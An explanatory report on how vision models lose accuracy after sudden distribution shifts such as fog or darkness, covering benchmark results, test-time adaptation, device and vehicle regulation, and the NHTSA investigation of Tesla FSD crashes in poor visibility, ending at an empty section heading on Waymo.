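# Reliability of Vision Models After a Sudden Distribution Shift, Before They Adapt

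## What is the window between a sudden shift and adaptation?

The window is the time from a sudden distribution shift until the first change to the vision model takes effect. A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead or a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Developers fit the model to a large collection of example images, measure how often its answers are right, and put it into service. A distribution shift is a difference between those examples and the images the model then receives. It can be sudden, as when a car drives into a fog bank or a hospital replaces an X-ray machine over a weekend. During the window, the model keeps producing answers at an error rate that nobody has measured.

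### Training, testing and freezing

Developers train a vision model on labelled images, each paired with the right answer. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that turn an image into an output, until the outputs mostly match the labels. Developers then test the model on labelled images they kept out of training. If it gets 950 of 1,000 right, its test accuracy is 95%.

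The value of that 95% depends on where the 1,000 test images came from. Chance alone could move the figure by about 1.4 points either way. A bigger test set would narrow that margin, but no number of test images helps if the next image comes from a different source. The standard assumption is that the images in training, testing and use are all independent draws from the same distribution. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), notes that this assumption often fails in deployment. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed in a real car, because it had come to depend on the one simple texture the engine used for every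 roadside.

After testing a model, developers usually freeze it, so its parameters do not change while it is in use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the train-then-infer paradigm. The textbook's example is a cat door with a camera, which the maker installs in a customer's house and then never updates unless something extreme happens.

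Freezing a model keeps the version in the field the same as the one testers examined, and regulators have built on this. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), which recommend that makers validate AI systems before deployment and seek recertification before significantly modifying certified functions through software updates. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union went further at a session of the forum's working party on automated vehicles, advising the group to consider a general ban on online learning in cars, according to notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects vehicle regulations.

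Medicine works in much the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, calls a frozen model "locked". The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from 2019, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result for the same input every time and does not change with use. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the US market were still locked. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA evaluates each device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, but the hospital around it may change.

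### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be an image and y its correct label. Their joint distribution p(x, y) equals p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) is how often each image appears and p(y|x) is how likely each label is to be correct for a given image. It also equals p(y) · p(x|y), where p(y) is how common each class is and p(x|y) describes what images in that class look like. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

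In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, when a driving model trained in clear weather is used in fog, cyclists look different in the images, but the correct label is still "cyclist."

In label shift, the classes change in frequency but not in appearance. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a medical model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased cases, then deployed in a region where the disease is very common.

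In concept shift, the correct label for a given input changes. The survey's example is a road surface whose appearance meant "safe" when dry but means "unsafe" when wet. This is purely concept shift only if the camera cannot see the water. If the wet road looks different, the inputs have changed too, and part of the shift is covariate. Concept shift is the hardest of these to handle from images alone. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same, so the change cannot be detected from the pictures.

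A real event can combine these types of shift. A new X-ray machine that arrives together with a new screening programme changes both the look of the films and the share of sick patients. An object from a class absent from training falls outside all three definitions, which all require a fixed list of labels. Many shifts do no damage. For example, a model may classify slightly darker images as well as before. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error, and only harmful shifts make the window before adaptation dangerous.

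### Accuracy, calibration and AUC

Calibration, like accuracy, can show how much a model has degraded. It is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model assigns 90% confidence to its predictions on 100 foggy images and gets 60 of them right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and any braking rule that relies on its confidence will use a figure that is too high.

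Medical studies often report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. AUC does not depend on the proportion of positive cases, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would not notice a label shift. Suppose a model flags 70% of diseased chest films and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones. In a clinic where 5% of patients are ill, its accuracy is about 94%, and 42% of the films it flags show disease. In a clinic where half are ill, its accuracy is 82.5%, and 93% of the films it flags show disease. The AUC is the same in both clinics because the model separates diseased lungs from healthy ones equally well, but a confidence figure that suited one clinic would be wrong in the other.

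### Sudden and gradual shifts

A shift is sudden if it is complete before the model or its operators can respond, so suddenness depends on the speed of the response as well as the speed of the change. Fog closes in within seconds. A new virus variant takes weeks to spread, but that is still sudden for a hospital's model if its maker updates it once a year.

A model has more time to adapt when the shift is gradual. In the textbook's example, a traffic camera's lens wears and its images degrade a little each month, so a few update steps on recent data may be enough to keep up. Researchers test adaptation to both sudden and gradual shifts. In the most common set-up, as Maharana and colleagues describe it, a stream of test images switches abruptly from one kind of corruption to another, while other benchmarks blend each corruption smoothly into the next.

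### The timeline

The table follows a car with an automated driving system into fog. The times are invented.

| Event | Car entering fog | What this event ends |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0 s: fog fills the camera's view | The period that the test accuracy described |
| First wrong output | 0.3 s: the model misses a parked van | |
| Alarm | 4 s: a monitor flags the images as unusual | The detection delay (4 s) |
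| Fallback | 6 s: the car starts to slow; at 12 s it stands still | Normal driving on the model's outputs |
| First model change | 20 s: an update to the parameters takes effect | The window (20 s) |
| Recovery | 50 s: error is back below a stated target | The recovery period (30 s) and the unreliable period (50 s) |

The detection delay runs from the shift to the alarm. The recovery period runs from the first model change until error is back below the target. The unreliable period is the window plus the recovery period.

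An operator can learn very little from the first wrong output after a shift, because the model also makes errors in normal conditions. If accuracy falls to 60% and errors are independent, a camera that classifies ten images a second makes its first error after 2.5 images on average, or a quarter of a second. But even at 95% accuracy in perfect weather, the same camera makes an error about every two seconds. An alarm therefore usually has to wait for more evidence, and some shifts never trigger one. A fallback doesn't always need an alarm, since a driver who sees fog can take over before any monitor reacts.

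A fallback is what a system does when it stops relying on the model, such as slowing, stopping or handing over to a person. EU law makes it part of the design. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the operating domain (which it calls the "operational design domain") as the conditions the maker specifically designed the system for, including limits of weather, place and time of day. It also defines a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings the vehicle to a stable, stopped state. Possible responses at the edge of the domain include lowering the top speed and stopping. The regulation lists fog, rain and sunlight as sources of hazard even when the system has no fault. This also describes the window, when the model works as designed but receives images it was not designed for.

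A fallback can therefore end the danger before the model has changed. At 12 seconds, the car in the table has stopped, but its model is as inaccurate as it was at one second, and the window lasts another eight seconds. Stopping on a busy road has its own risks, which is why the regulation refers to reducing the risk of a crash. The fog may also lift before anyone updates the model, and accuracy then returns without adaptation. If the model is frozen, only a fallback or a change in the weather can end the danger during the journey.

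### The first change, and what it leaves undone

The window closes when a change to the model takes effect, which may be well after the change was developed. The FDA separates adaptation into learning, which produces the algorithm's new behaviour, and updating, in which the manufacturer deploys the new version. If a manufacturer retrains a model in March and installs it at a hospital in June, the window at that hospital lasts until June.

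Regulation can cause part of that wait. According to the Congressional Research Service, changes to a device already on the US market generally require a new submission to the FDA unless they follow a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the maker sets out planned modifications and how it will assess them. Congress authorised these plans in 2022. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reported that most makers of AI devices do not use them, citing a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues.

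Test-time adaptation aims to shorten the window by updating the model during use, from the unlabelled inputs it receives. For each batch of images x the parameters θ move a small step, of size α, in the direction that lowers a loss L:

θ(new) = θ(old) − α · ∇L(x; θ(old))

Without labels, L has to come from the model's own outputs. TENT, an early method that many later ones build on, uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an output is: H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the probability the model gives to class c. With two classes, a 50/50 output has an entropy of 0.69 and a 95/5 output has 0.20. TENT lowers the entropy by adjusting only the normalisation layers, the parts of the network that rescale its internal signals, so the update takes little compute. However, lowering entropy makes outputs more confident whether or not they are right, and Maharana and colleagues list the build-up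 of errors from early bad updates as one of the field's two main problems, along with the model's gradual loss of what it learned in training.

Even a method that adapts continuously has a window. If it updates on batches of 200 images, a camera that classifies ten images a second takes 20 seconds to fill the first batch.

The first update seldom completes adaptation. In *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026), researchers abruptly switched an image classifier to one of five severe corruptions, including fog, then gave it 40 updates with 15 labelled images each. Error fell by about 58% from its level just after the switch. For a model whose error had jumped from 5% to 40%, a cut of that size would leave about 17%, more than three times the original rate, even after 600 labelled images. A car driving through fog would have nobody to label those images. *A Unified Taxonomy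 and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026), which covers programs that learn from rewards, reports the immediate impact of a shift separately from the score for later adaptation. Evaluations of vision models need the same separation, since a method can recover well after being useless for the first 20 seconds.

### Counting the extra errors

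A rough measure of what a window costs is the number of errors beyond those the model would have made anyway:

extra errors = drop in accuracy × decisions per unit of time × duration

If a camera classifies 10 images a second and its accuracy falls from 95% to 60% for 20 seconds, it makes 70 extra errors on 200 images. A hospital model that reads 200 X-rays a day and loses 5 percentage points of accuracy for 60 days makes 600 extra errors on 12,000 X-rays. That is more than eight times as many extra errors from a drop one-seventh the size. The hospital model makes only ten extra errors a day, which is few enough to pass for ordinary variation on any single day.

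Engineers or operators can act on each factor. A more robust model shrinks the drop. Faster detection and faster updates shorten the duration. A fallback means fewer decisions depend on the model. With the times in the table, 21 of the camera's 70 extra errors come before the car begins to slow, 21 while it is slowing and 28 after it has stopped, when they matter far less.

The count alone does not measure harm. Consecutive video frames show mostly the same objects, so 70 wrong frames may mean that the model missed one pedestrian for seven seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 100 metres in that time. The 600 films belong mostly to different patients, and how many are harmed depends on whether a radiologist also reads the films.

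## How much accuracy do vision models lose when weather or light changes?

When weather or light changes, vision models lose anywhere from almost none to more than half of their score. Darkness has usually reduced accuracy more than rain or snow. Fog has caused anything from no measurable loss to near-total failure, depending on its thickness, the model's task and its training images. The drop in accuracy is the first factor in the count of extra errors, and researchers can measure it before deployment by testing a frozen model on pictures of bad weather.

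### Simulated weather: ImageNet-C

The best-known test of how weather and light affect image classifiers is ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it. The test is built from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs were altered by computer in 15 ways, at five strengths each, to make 75 altered versions of the set. Four of the alterations imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and the rest add noise, blur or digital faults such as heavy compression. The benchmark's rules discourage developers from training on the alterations, so each one is a covariate shift that the model has not been trained to handle.

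The benchmark scores a model against AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For each alteration c, with error rates E summed over the five strengths s:

CE(c) = 100 × Σ E(model, c, s) / Σ E(AlexNet, c, s)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 alterations. ResNet-50, for years a default network in vision research, scored 76.7, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Its scores on individual alterations included 57 for brightness, 66 for fog, 75 for frost and 78 for snow.

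These are ratios, not error rates. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50's accuracy on the altered images is 39.2%, averaged over all types and strengths of alteration. Its accuracy on the originals is about 76%. The loss of 37 points is close to the 35-point loss in the earlier example of a camera whose accuracy fell from 95% to 60%, although the average covers noise and blur as well as weather.

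Error on unaltered photographs fell from 43.5% with AlexNet to 23.9% with ResNet-50. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the newer networks lost about as much accuracy as the older ones when the images were degraded.

### Real streets: ACDC

A car needs more than one label per picture, so segmentation models assign a class such as road, pavement or person to every pixel. The usual score for each class is intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators gave that class, divided by the number that either gave it. mIoU is the average of this score over all classes.

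For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland for several days and collected 4,006 images, about 1,000 each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. They then tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of about 3,000 finely labelled street scenes in good daytime conditions. One model, HRNet, scored 80.4% on Cityscapes and 35.3% on ACDC. The table gives its scores on 500 test images per condition, next to those of an HRNet trained on ACDC's 1,600 training images.

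| Condition | HRNet, trained on Cityscapes (mIoU, %) | HRNet, trained on ACDC (mIoU, %) | Remaining gap to 80.4% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38.4 | 74.7 | 5.7 |
| Night | 20.6 | 65.3 | 15.1 |
| Rain | 44.8 | 77.7 | 2.7 |
| Snow | 35.1 | 76.3 | 4.1 |
| All | 35.3 | 75.0 | 5.4 |

Across all conditions, the Cityscapes-trained HRNet scored 68% on cars, 39% on people and only 11% on pavements. A self-driving car that mistakes pavement for road loses one of its main cues about where pedestrians stand.

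HRNet did best of the four networks that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on ACDC. Among the five trained only on Cityscapes, it came second to last, behind the older RefineNet, which scored 43.7%. The researchers suspected that HRNet had overfitted to Cityscapes. When they trained it on both datasets, it reached 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so becoming more robust to weather did not reduce its accuracy in good conditions.

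The researchers kept only stretches of video in which the bad weather was intense, so a typical drizzle would probably reduce accuracy less. They also used a different camera from the one used for Cityscapes, which may account for some of the 45-point loss.

### Object detection in 2026

A detector draws a box around each object and names it. The mAP50 score counts a box as correct if its overlap with the annotators' box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. The score combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector reports, then averages over classes, so a perfect detector scores 1.

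Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested them unchanged on ACDC. Relative to clear weather, their scores fell by 0 to 3% in fog, 16 to 24% in snow, 19 to 35% in rain and 50 to 63% at night. The 63% drop was for DETR, which was already weak in clear weather, scoring only 0.28. YOLO11m was the strongest of the five.

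| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects in the night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 2,000 |
| Person | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 829 |
| Bus | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 57 |
| Truck | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 22 |
| Mean (mAP50) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 | |
| Test images | 3,563 | 490 | 1,661 | 496 | 487 | |

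The mean gives every class equal weight, so 22 trucks count as much as 2,000 cars. YOLO11m found five of those trucks. Without buses and trucks, its loss at night is 27% instead of 54%. YOLO11m missed 45% of people in clear daylight and 64% at night, a result that comes from a larger sample and matters more for safety.

The lack of any loss in fog also calls for caution, because a better score on buses offset a 10% loss on people, and the fog images contain only 23 buses. The fog images also had about four cars each, compared with eleven in the clear test set. Cars are easier to find when they don't hide one another, so the emptier streets could mask some of the damage from fog. Even so, the result is closer to HRNet's than it looks. In fog, HRNet still scored 67% on cars, while its scores fell to 19% on pavements and 4% on riders. Car scores held up fairly well in both studies, and Mahin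 and colleagues tested only cars, buses, trucks and people, so their detectors never had to find pavements.

Each detector's result comes from a single training run. The rain figures are based on 1,661 rainy images, but the original ACDC has only 1,000, so not all of them come from that set.

Mahin and colleagues also measured calibration. For the three YOLO detectors, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct boxes stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. For DETR, it grew from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. A small gap is only partly reassuring because the measure covers only the boxes a detector draws, which leaves out missed objects such as the 17 trucks YOLO11m failed to detect.

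### Large pretrained models

Since about 2021, developers have increasingly started with a network already trained on a huge and varied collection of images, then fitted it to their own task. Meta's DINOv3, which has seven billion parameters, is a recent example. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a test in which its developers froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on top. It classified 88.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2.

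DINOv3's average error rate on the altered images is 19.6% if the published figure is a plain error rate. It is lower if the figure is an mCE, the benchmark's usual measure, because mCE divides a model's error rates by AlexNet's, which are below 100%. Either way, DINOv3 loses at most 8 percentage points of accuracy on these images, less than a quarter of the 37 points ResNet-50 loses. The figure combines weather with noise and blur, so we can't tell from it how much of DINOv3's loss comes from snow or fog.

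Good accuracy on clean photographs does not guarantee robustness. SigLIP 2, which was trained on images paired with text, beat DINOv3 by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet but scored 30.0 on ImageNet-C.

The clearest evidence for street scenes comes from the 2024 BRAVO challenge, in which entrants could train only on Cityscapes and the organisers tested on ACDC and several artificially altered sets. The winners compared two small networks of the same design and size (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024, *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*). The one with ordinary ImageNet pretraining reached an mIoU of 44.9%, and the one with DINOv2's much larger pretraining reached 66.5%. Their largest networks reached about 78%. These averages mix ACDC with the artificial sets and exclude pixels hidden by a flare or a foreign object, so they cannot be compared directly with HRNet's 35.3%.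 The organisers received nearly 100 entries and also concluded that large-scale pretraining mattered (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*).

BRAVO also tested glare, but only on 308 Cityscapes images with artificial light flares. Its scores for single test sets combine mIoU with measures of confidence. A large DINOv2 network scored 72.4 with flares, 73.8 with artificial raindrops on the lens and 69.4 on ACDC. SegFormer-B5, an older kind of network, scored 50.6, 51.5 and 45.5. Both did worst on ACDC, which shows real bad weather. The flare test excludes pixels that the glare hides completely, though a low sun may hide the whole middle of a driver's view.

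Pretraining does not always help this much. *U-SEG* (2026) describes repeated attempts to reproduce DINOv2's advantage on street scenes. On Cityscapes, the DINOv2 network did worse than a basic ResNet-50, though a small version won easily on ADE20K, a more varied dataset. The researchers concluded that street datasets were too uniform for the pretrained network to help much. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026), several models that match image regions to class names written in text scored only 37 to 45% on ACDC. They were trained on seven Cityscapes classes and tested on 19, so unfamiliar classes account for part of the low scores. Scores on cars ranged from 68 to 80%, but no model in the comparison exceeded 15% on riders.

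A large network's pretraining data may include thousands of foggy photographs, so fog may hardly be a distribution shift for it. Kerssies and colleagues chose DINOv2 partly because its pretraining images were varied. Such a network's good score in fog does not show how accurate it would be in conditions absent from its pretraining.

### Why accuracy falls

**Lost information.** Fog scatters light, which dims an object and lays a grey veil over it. A standard physical model gives the brightness that reaches the camera from an object at distance d:

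observed = t × true brightness + (1 − t) × brightness of the fog, where t = e^(−βd)

The density β is about 3 divided by the visibility. Suppose visibility is 100 metres and a pedestrian's coat differs from the wall behind it by 40 of an 8-bit camera's 256 brightness levels. The difference shrinks to 19 levels at 25 metres, 9 at 50 metres and 2 at 100 metres, where sensor noise can easily hide it. Distant pedestrians also occupy few pixels. Sakaridis and colleagues found that networks trained specifically on fog still did worse on people, riders and bicycles than networks trained and tested in the other conditions. They thought the probable reason was the combination of low contrast and few pixels. Darkness also removes information, because an unlit truck and an unlit wall may both appear black.

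**Stored normalisation statistics.** In many image networks, the normalisation layers are of a kind called batch normalisation. Each signal they rescale, or feature, is a number such as how strongly a patch of the image resembles a vertical edge. During training, the layer records the feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ. In use, it converts each new value a to

z = (a − μ) / σ

A frozen model keeps the recorded μ and σ. Suppose they are 0 and 1, and fog moves the feature's mean to 2. A patch that is ordinary for fog then has a value of 2, and the layer passes it on as z = 2. If the training values followed a bell curve, only about 2% of them were that high, so later layers receive an extreme value for an ordinary patch. If the layer used the mean for fog instead, it would pass on 0.

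Suppose the next layer computes a pedestrian score and gives this feature a weight of −1.5. Every score then drops by 3. A pedestrian who would have scored 2 now scores −1. A logistic function converts these scores to probabilities of 88% and 27%, so the pedestrian falls below a 50% threshold. Fog also narrows the feature's spread. If its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.25, the next layer receives a difference of 0.5 between a pedestrian and the background instead of 2.

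Schneider and colleagues replaced the stored statistics with ones computed from the altered images, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% and recovered just under a third of the loss. Versions of ResNet-50 that store no such statistics did only slightly better than the standard version, with an mCE of about 72 instead of 76.7, so most of the loss has other causes. For a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, replacing the statistics changed the mCE by only 0.1. Vision transformers, a newer design, generally do not store batch statistics, but Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) found in *NEO* that altered images still shift their final features in largely the same direction.

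**Reliance on texture and background.** A network that recognises buses by the shine of their paint will fail when rain changes the shine, even if the outline stays sharp. One remedy is to repaint the training photographs in the styles of different artworks, so that texture no longer predicts the class and the network has to rely on shape. Schneider and colleagues report 45.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 trained this way, six points above one with standard training. Replacing the normalisation statistics as well raised accuracy to 53.1%, so the two causes of error overlap only partly.

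*Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (2025) describes a related remedy for street scenes, which reduces each image to its local contrasts before segmentation. This helped five networks trained on Cityscapes on ACDC's fog and snow images but not on its rain images, possibly because drops and reflections add extra edges.

The BRAVO organisers included 329 Cityscapes images with their backgrounds replaced by random ones, to test how much models rely on background. SegFormer-B5 scored 39.1 on these images on the combined scale, even lower than its 45.5 in real bad weather. The large DINOv2 network scored about 70 on both.

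### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

If an image lacks the information, no model can recover it. Call the lowest error that any model could reach the best error, and the rest of a model's error its excess. The loss from fog then splits in two:

loss = (best error in fog − best error in clear air) + (excess in fog − excess in clear air)

When weather or light changes, some of the rise in a model's error is unavoidable with a given camera, because even the best possible model would make more errors. A better model could reduce the rest. Suppose a model's error rises from 5% to 40%, while the lowest error possible with that camera rises from 2% to 12%. Then 10 of the 35 added percentage points are unavoidable, and a better model could avoid the other 25.

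Nobody can directly measure the lowest possible error in bad conditions, but the error of a model trained on those conditions gives an upper bound. HRNet lost 45 points between Cityscapes and ACDC, and training on ACDC recovered all but 5.4 of them, so about 88% of the loss was avoidable. A better network might have recovered more, so the unavoidable loss is probably smaller than 5.4 points, provided that the two test sets are otherwise equally hard. At night, a gap of 15 points remained after training on ACDC.

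Some of the recovered loss may have had causes other than weather. Sakaridis and colleagues also trained a different network, DeepLabv3+, on one condition at a time, and each version beat the clear-weather Cityscapes model in all the other conditions. A model trained only on night scenes scored 58.5% in fog, compared with 45.7% for the Cityscapes model. Night scenes contain no fog, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps the look of Swiss streets and of the new camera's images.

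Training on foggy images recovers far less accuracy in thick fog than in moderate fog. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested YOLOv5m, a detector of small drones, in ten grades of artificial fog, using a stricter version of mAP that also requires closer-fitting boxes. When the detector was trained on clear images, its score fell by 0.194 in the lightest fog and by 0.545 in the heaviest, to 0.022. Retraining it on an even mix of clear and foggy images raised its score by 0.320 in moderate fog but by only 0.071 in the heaviest. About seven-eighths of the loss in the heaviest fog remained, even though the new training images included fog of that grade.

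Another sensor, such as radar, may still capture information that a camera loses in bad weather. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compares systems that describe road scenes from a camera or from radar. It scores them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects reported. The camera system scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, and by the study's measure more than 90% of its output described objects that were not there. Both radar systems stayed above 0.44. Training on foggy examples might have prevented some of the camera's errors, but none of the systems, including the radar ones, had trained on fog or light snow.

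ACDC's annotators first labelled each image on its own and left blank whatever they could not identify with certainty. They then consulted the video and a clear-weather photograph of the same place. The researchers marked the pixels whose labels changed as ones a person could not reliably identify from the image alone. They also calculated how much a model's score would rise if it could flag exactly those pixels as uncertain. For DeepLabv3+, the rise was 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog and 1.5 in both rain and snow. HRNet's gap was also largest at night and next largest in fog.

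The annotators' work can't be used as a human accuracy score, because they took 3.3 hours per image on average and a driver has about a second. Hendrycks and Dietterich state that snow and blur do not confuse people, but they give no human scores on ImageNet-C. They cite a 2017 experiment by Dodge and Karam in which people outperformed networks on noisy and blurred images, even after the networks had trained on such images. The experiment did not cover weather.

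### Simulated and real weather

Simulation lets researchers change the weather or light in an image while keeping everything else the same. If a model recognises the object in a photograph but fails when fog is added to the same photograph, the fog caused the failure. Researchers can also increase the fog's density step by step, as in the drone study, to find the point at which accuracy drops sharply. Driving simulators, such as the one used to make the SHIFT dataset, do the same for whole video sequences.

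The added fog may differ from real fog, however. ImageNet-C overlays random cloud patterns on the whole photograph, so near objects can disappear as easily as far ones. ACDC shows that training on some simulated fog does little to prepare a model for real fog. A segmentation method trained on artificially fogged Cityscapes images scored 45.6% in real fog, no better than the 46.4% RefineNet scored after training only on clear images. A method that also trained on real foggy scenes from Zurich scored 51.2%.

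Real images show how a model performs in actual weather, including with wet lenses, headlight reflections and snow on the road. But they make it harder to tell why accuracy fell, because the streets, traffic and camera usually change along with the weather. ACDC partly addresses this by pairing each bad-weather image with one that the same camera took at nearly the same spot in clear conditions. Comparing a model's scores on the two images would largely rule out the street and the camera as explanations. Differences in traffic would remain, as would the effect of the windscreen, because the camera was behind it in fog, rain and snow but in front of it on clear days.

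## What has happened when deployed vehicles met sudden changes?

Different parts of the driving system have failed when deployed cars met glare, fog, floodwater, dark traffic signals or smoke, and the failure was not always in perception. Four cases from American roads illustrate this. In 2023, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. Waymo robotaxis stalled during a San Francisco power outage in December 2025, and a flood in Texas swept away an empty Waymo in April 2026. In July 2026, Zoox recalled its software because its robotaxis might respond incorrectly to smoke.

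Benchmarks such as ACDC test only perception, which identifies what is around the car. A driving system also has a monitor that checks whether perception is still reliable, software that plans the car's path and speed, and a fallback. A car that perceives a hazard correctly can still have an accident if one of the other parts fails.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added what it calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

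On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine, still with one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation.

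In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor missed the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perception and the monitor therefore failed together, leaving the driver almost no time to take over. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres every second, so a driver warned one second before impact can hardly begin to brake. NHTSA's summaries do not describe the fatal crash separately, so they do not show which condition the car met or whether it detected the pedestrian.

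Tesla had also made the warning less conspicuous. In 2024 it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July. NHTSA asked for Tesla's reasons and any studies of the effect on drivers. It wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. It also asked Tesla to assess the accuracy of 15 public statements about FSD, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

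Designers have a reason to limit a monitor's warnings, because a driver who hears one in every patch of harmless haze will start to ignore them. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla what it has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes made the monitor miss more real cases. If so, the changes may have made the drive smoother but the warnings later, though NHTSA has not claimed this.

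Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, or that it would have affected the other six. In April 2025, Tesla announced "direct photon counting", a way of using camera data that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Even if this works, it would not restore the contrast lost in fog or dust.

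On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) calls this the last investigative step, but the upgrade is not a finding that the cars are defective. The notice that opened the analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the investigation from about 2.4 million vehicles to an estimated 3,203,754 and adds six recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA is now concerned about both the original monitor and Tesla's updated version.

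Tesla's answers to the July letter could eventually show how long each step took. NHTSA asked how long the monitor takes to detect poor visibility, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Neither the document's title nor radar's far better performance than a camera in the fog tests described earlier establishes whether radar would have prevented the crashes in these nine cases.

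Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA's questions. In the *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes and the history of updates. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). That was almost three years after the fatal crash and two years after NHTSA opened the case.

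### Waymo and flooded roads

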